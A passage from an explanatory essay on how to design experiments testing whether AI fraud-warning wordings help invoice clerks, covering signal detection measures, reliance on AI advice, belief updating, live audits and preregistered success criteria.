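Invoices also vary, so if every participant sees the same overcharge, the result may depend on something peculiar to it, however many people take part. Using twenty or so planted problems reduces this risk, but the formula above doesn't account for variation between invoices. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends simulating the experiment many times, with random differences between people and between items, and counting how often the analysis detects the effect. It finds that a common design for evaluating language software,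 with three raters and 100 items, could reliably detect only large effects.

### When decisions matter more than beliefs

A company may care less about what clerks believe than about which invoices they hold. Signal detection theory separates how well people tell fraudulent invoices from honest ones, called sensitivity or d′, from how ready they are to hold any invoice, called bias or c. If H is the share of frauds they hold and F is the share of honest invoices they hold,

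**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]**

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative c means people hold invoices readily.

| | Frauds held | Honest invoices held | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Warning A | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Warning B | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

Both warnings in this made-up example help clerks catch more fraud. But warning A only makes them more suspicious of every invoice, while warning B makes them better at telling fraudulent invoices from legitimate ones.

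A clerk who catches all five frauds in her set has an H of 100%, which makes z infinite. The usual correction, described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total, so 5 out of 5 becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used these measures in an experiment with 290 people, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was about the same with and without recommendations, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said the theme was there. Their c was 0.19 lower than without AI, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with explanations and signs of uncertainty. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation showed no clear shift.

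Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but people without AI were very reluctant to say a theme was present (c was about 1.2), so needing less evidence wasn't necessarily worse. The best threshold depends on the costs and the base rate. In a simplified form of the rule in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a clerk should check an invoice when the likelihood ratio of her own evidence is above

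**(odds against fraud) × (cost of a needless check / net gain from catching a fraud)**

If a check costs 20 dollars and a fraud costs 1,000, the threshold for invoices flagged by the first assistant is 99/16 × 20/980, or about 0.13. She should check these invoices unless her own reading divides the odds of fraud by about eight or more. For unflagged invoices the threshold is about 9.6, so she should check only if her reading multiplies the odds by at least that much. A good warning should therefore shift c a lot, and the researcher should compare the observed shift with the one these thresholds imply instead of treating any shift as harm. Bartlett and McCarley cite earlier studies in which people moved their threshold in the right direction after a warning, but not far enough.

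The same measures can show whether people know when to believe the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments. When the AI disagreed with their own answer, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. Treating correct advice as the signal gives a d′ of only 0.43, meaning people could barely tell good advice from bad, and a c of 0.63, meaning they were reluctant to accept either.

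A format can bring people's overall reliance on an AI closer to the right level without helping them see when its recommendation is better than their own. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-analyses an experiment and suggests that having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation can have this effect.

Berger and colleagues also tested an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22 to 49% of cases. A company with enough staff could include this arrangement as an extra condition in its test, since it may be best to withhold some warnings unless a clerk's own judgment disagrees with the AI's.

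### Testing over time

A clerk experiences her hundredth flag differently from her first, so a single session with a few invoices can't show how a warning will work after a month. At 14% precision, a participant needs to see about 50 flags to encounter seven correct ones. Only half the participants should learn after each invoice whether the flag was right, because many workers never find out.

With feedback, the researcher can compare each change in trust with the change that Bayes' rule requires. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses this formula:

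**correct change = (outcome − current belief) / (firmness of the first belief + number of outcomes seen)**

The outcome counts as 100% if the AI was right and 0% if it was wrong. Suppose a clerk expects half the flags to be right, as firmly as if she had already seen four outcomes. If the next flag is false, it is one outcome in five, so her belief should move a fifth of the way from 50% to 0%, a drop of 10 points to 40%. If it drops to 25%, it has fallen 2.5 times as far as it should have. The researchers estimate how firmly people hold a belief by asking them beforehand what they would believe after one correct or one incorrect result.

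Without feedback, people may judge the assistant by how often it agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes experiments that compared people with and without feedback and varied how closely an adviser's agreement with them matched its accuracy. An invoice test could also vary this match by including wrong flags that look plausible and correct flags that look odd.

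A test should report results from early and late trials separately. Benk and Miller's participants had ten trials with feedback and then ten without. Those who saw simple or explained recommendations needed less evidence in the second set than in the first, which a single average would have hidden. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* reports no change in how people responded over 160 rounds of the age-guessing experiment, where they got no feedback.

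### Testing in live use

A format that does well in these tasks still has to work in a real office. The company can randomly assign each clerk one version of the warning, or switch versions each month in random order. It should record which flags clerks check, how long the checks take, what clerks decide and what later turns out to be true.

Surveys can't replace these records. Del Gaizo and colleagues point out that their survey of radiologists couldn't establish whether the AI changed anyone's diagnoses. They also cite DECIDE-AI, guidance on early live tests of medical AI, as a reason to study how a tool fits into daily work and what burdens it adds, as well as its accuracy.

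The company also has to audit invoices that nobody flagged, or it will never learn what the assistant misses and whether clerks have stopped looking. The first assistant leaves 20 frauds among 9,425 unflagged invoices, so an audit of 500 of them would find one on average and would have about a one in three chance of finding none. Even if it found none, the unflagged invoices could still include more than 50 frauds. To find about ten, auditors would have to read some 4,700 invoices, which would take nearly 160 hours at two minutes each.

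The company would find more frauds per hour by auditing more of the invoices that scored just below the assistant's cut-off. It would also need to sample the rest and adjust its estimates for the different sampling rates. It could also add made-up invoices with known problems to the queue, after telling clerks that it does this and making sure nobody can pay them.

Flagged invoices that clerks have cleared need an audit too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on US food benefits, with ordinary review of the cases the AI doesn't flag. That review can catch errors the AI missed, but nobody rechecks a flagged case after its reviewer. The system is therefore more vulnerable to reviewers failing to correct flagged errors than to the AI failing to flag them. Improving the AI's detection rate also doesn't help with types of error it can't detect at all.

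### Deciding in advance what counts as success

With so many measures, nearly any warning will look good on something. The researchers should therefore write down beforehand which results would count for or against a format:

| Measure | Counts for the format | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Typical score nearer 1 than with the bare flag | Typical score further from 1, or a good average that hides two extreme groups |
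| True warnings | People act on at least as many | People dismiss more of them |
| Planted problem | People find it about as often as with no warning | People find it clearly less often |
| Decisions | Higher d′, or c closer to the best threshold | Lower d′, or c further from it |
| Cost | Lower total for checks and missed frauds | Higher total |

The row on true warnings is needed because a message can make clerks' beliefs more accurate and still lose the company money. "Most invoices flagged like this turn out to be fine" may bring beliefs closer to 14% but also lead clerks to skip the check. If the new wording saves 100 needless checks but clerks let through three more frauds, the company gains 2,000 dollars from the first change and loses 3,000 from the second.

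"About as often" also needs to be defined with a number. Berger and colleagues treated differences of less than one percentage point as too small to matter in practice. A company might accept a drop of up to five points in how often people find the planted problem. With 355 people per condition, a test that found no difference would still have a margin of error of about seven points either way, so it couldn't rule out a five-point drop. That would take more than 1,000 people per condition, so a test designed to detect harm may be far too small to show that a presentation is safe.

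Publishing the plan also lets readers see which predictions failed. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know". They reported that none of their three experiments supported this. Plans can change for good reasons. Moher and colleagues removed eight people who had let too many trials time out, using a rule they added after a reviewer raised concerns. They state that the rule wasn't in the original plan.

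### Online participants and planted errors

Researchers can test thousands of people online, but most of them have never processed an invoice and won't have to explain a lost payment to a manager. They may search less than a clerk whose job is at stake, or more than a tired one. It makes sense to compare all the wordings online first, then test the best two with invoice clerks.

Experts in an experiment don't behave quite as they do at work either. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study by Bernstein and colleagues often took part on days set aside for research or office work, so they were probably less tired than on a normal shift. To encourage effort, the researchers also told them that their performance would be compared with their colleagues'.

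A more basic problem is that planting errors makes fraud unrealistically common. At a base rate of 1%, a participant who reads 40 invoices has a one in three chance of seeing any fraud, so researchers have to add many more fraudulent invoices. Kunar and Watson's results suggest that wording can have a different effect when problems are common. Running the same test at two or three base rates shows whether the effect of a wording shrinks as problems get rarer. If it does, the laboratory result probably overstates the effect for a company where only 1 invoice in 100 is fraudulent.

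The researcher also chooses which errors to plant, and may pick ones that are easier to find than real frauds or less like the assistant's usual mistakes. Using past invoices that the assistant and the clerks got wrong would reduce this problem, but the company only knows about the frauds that somebody eventually caught.
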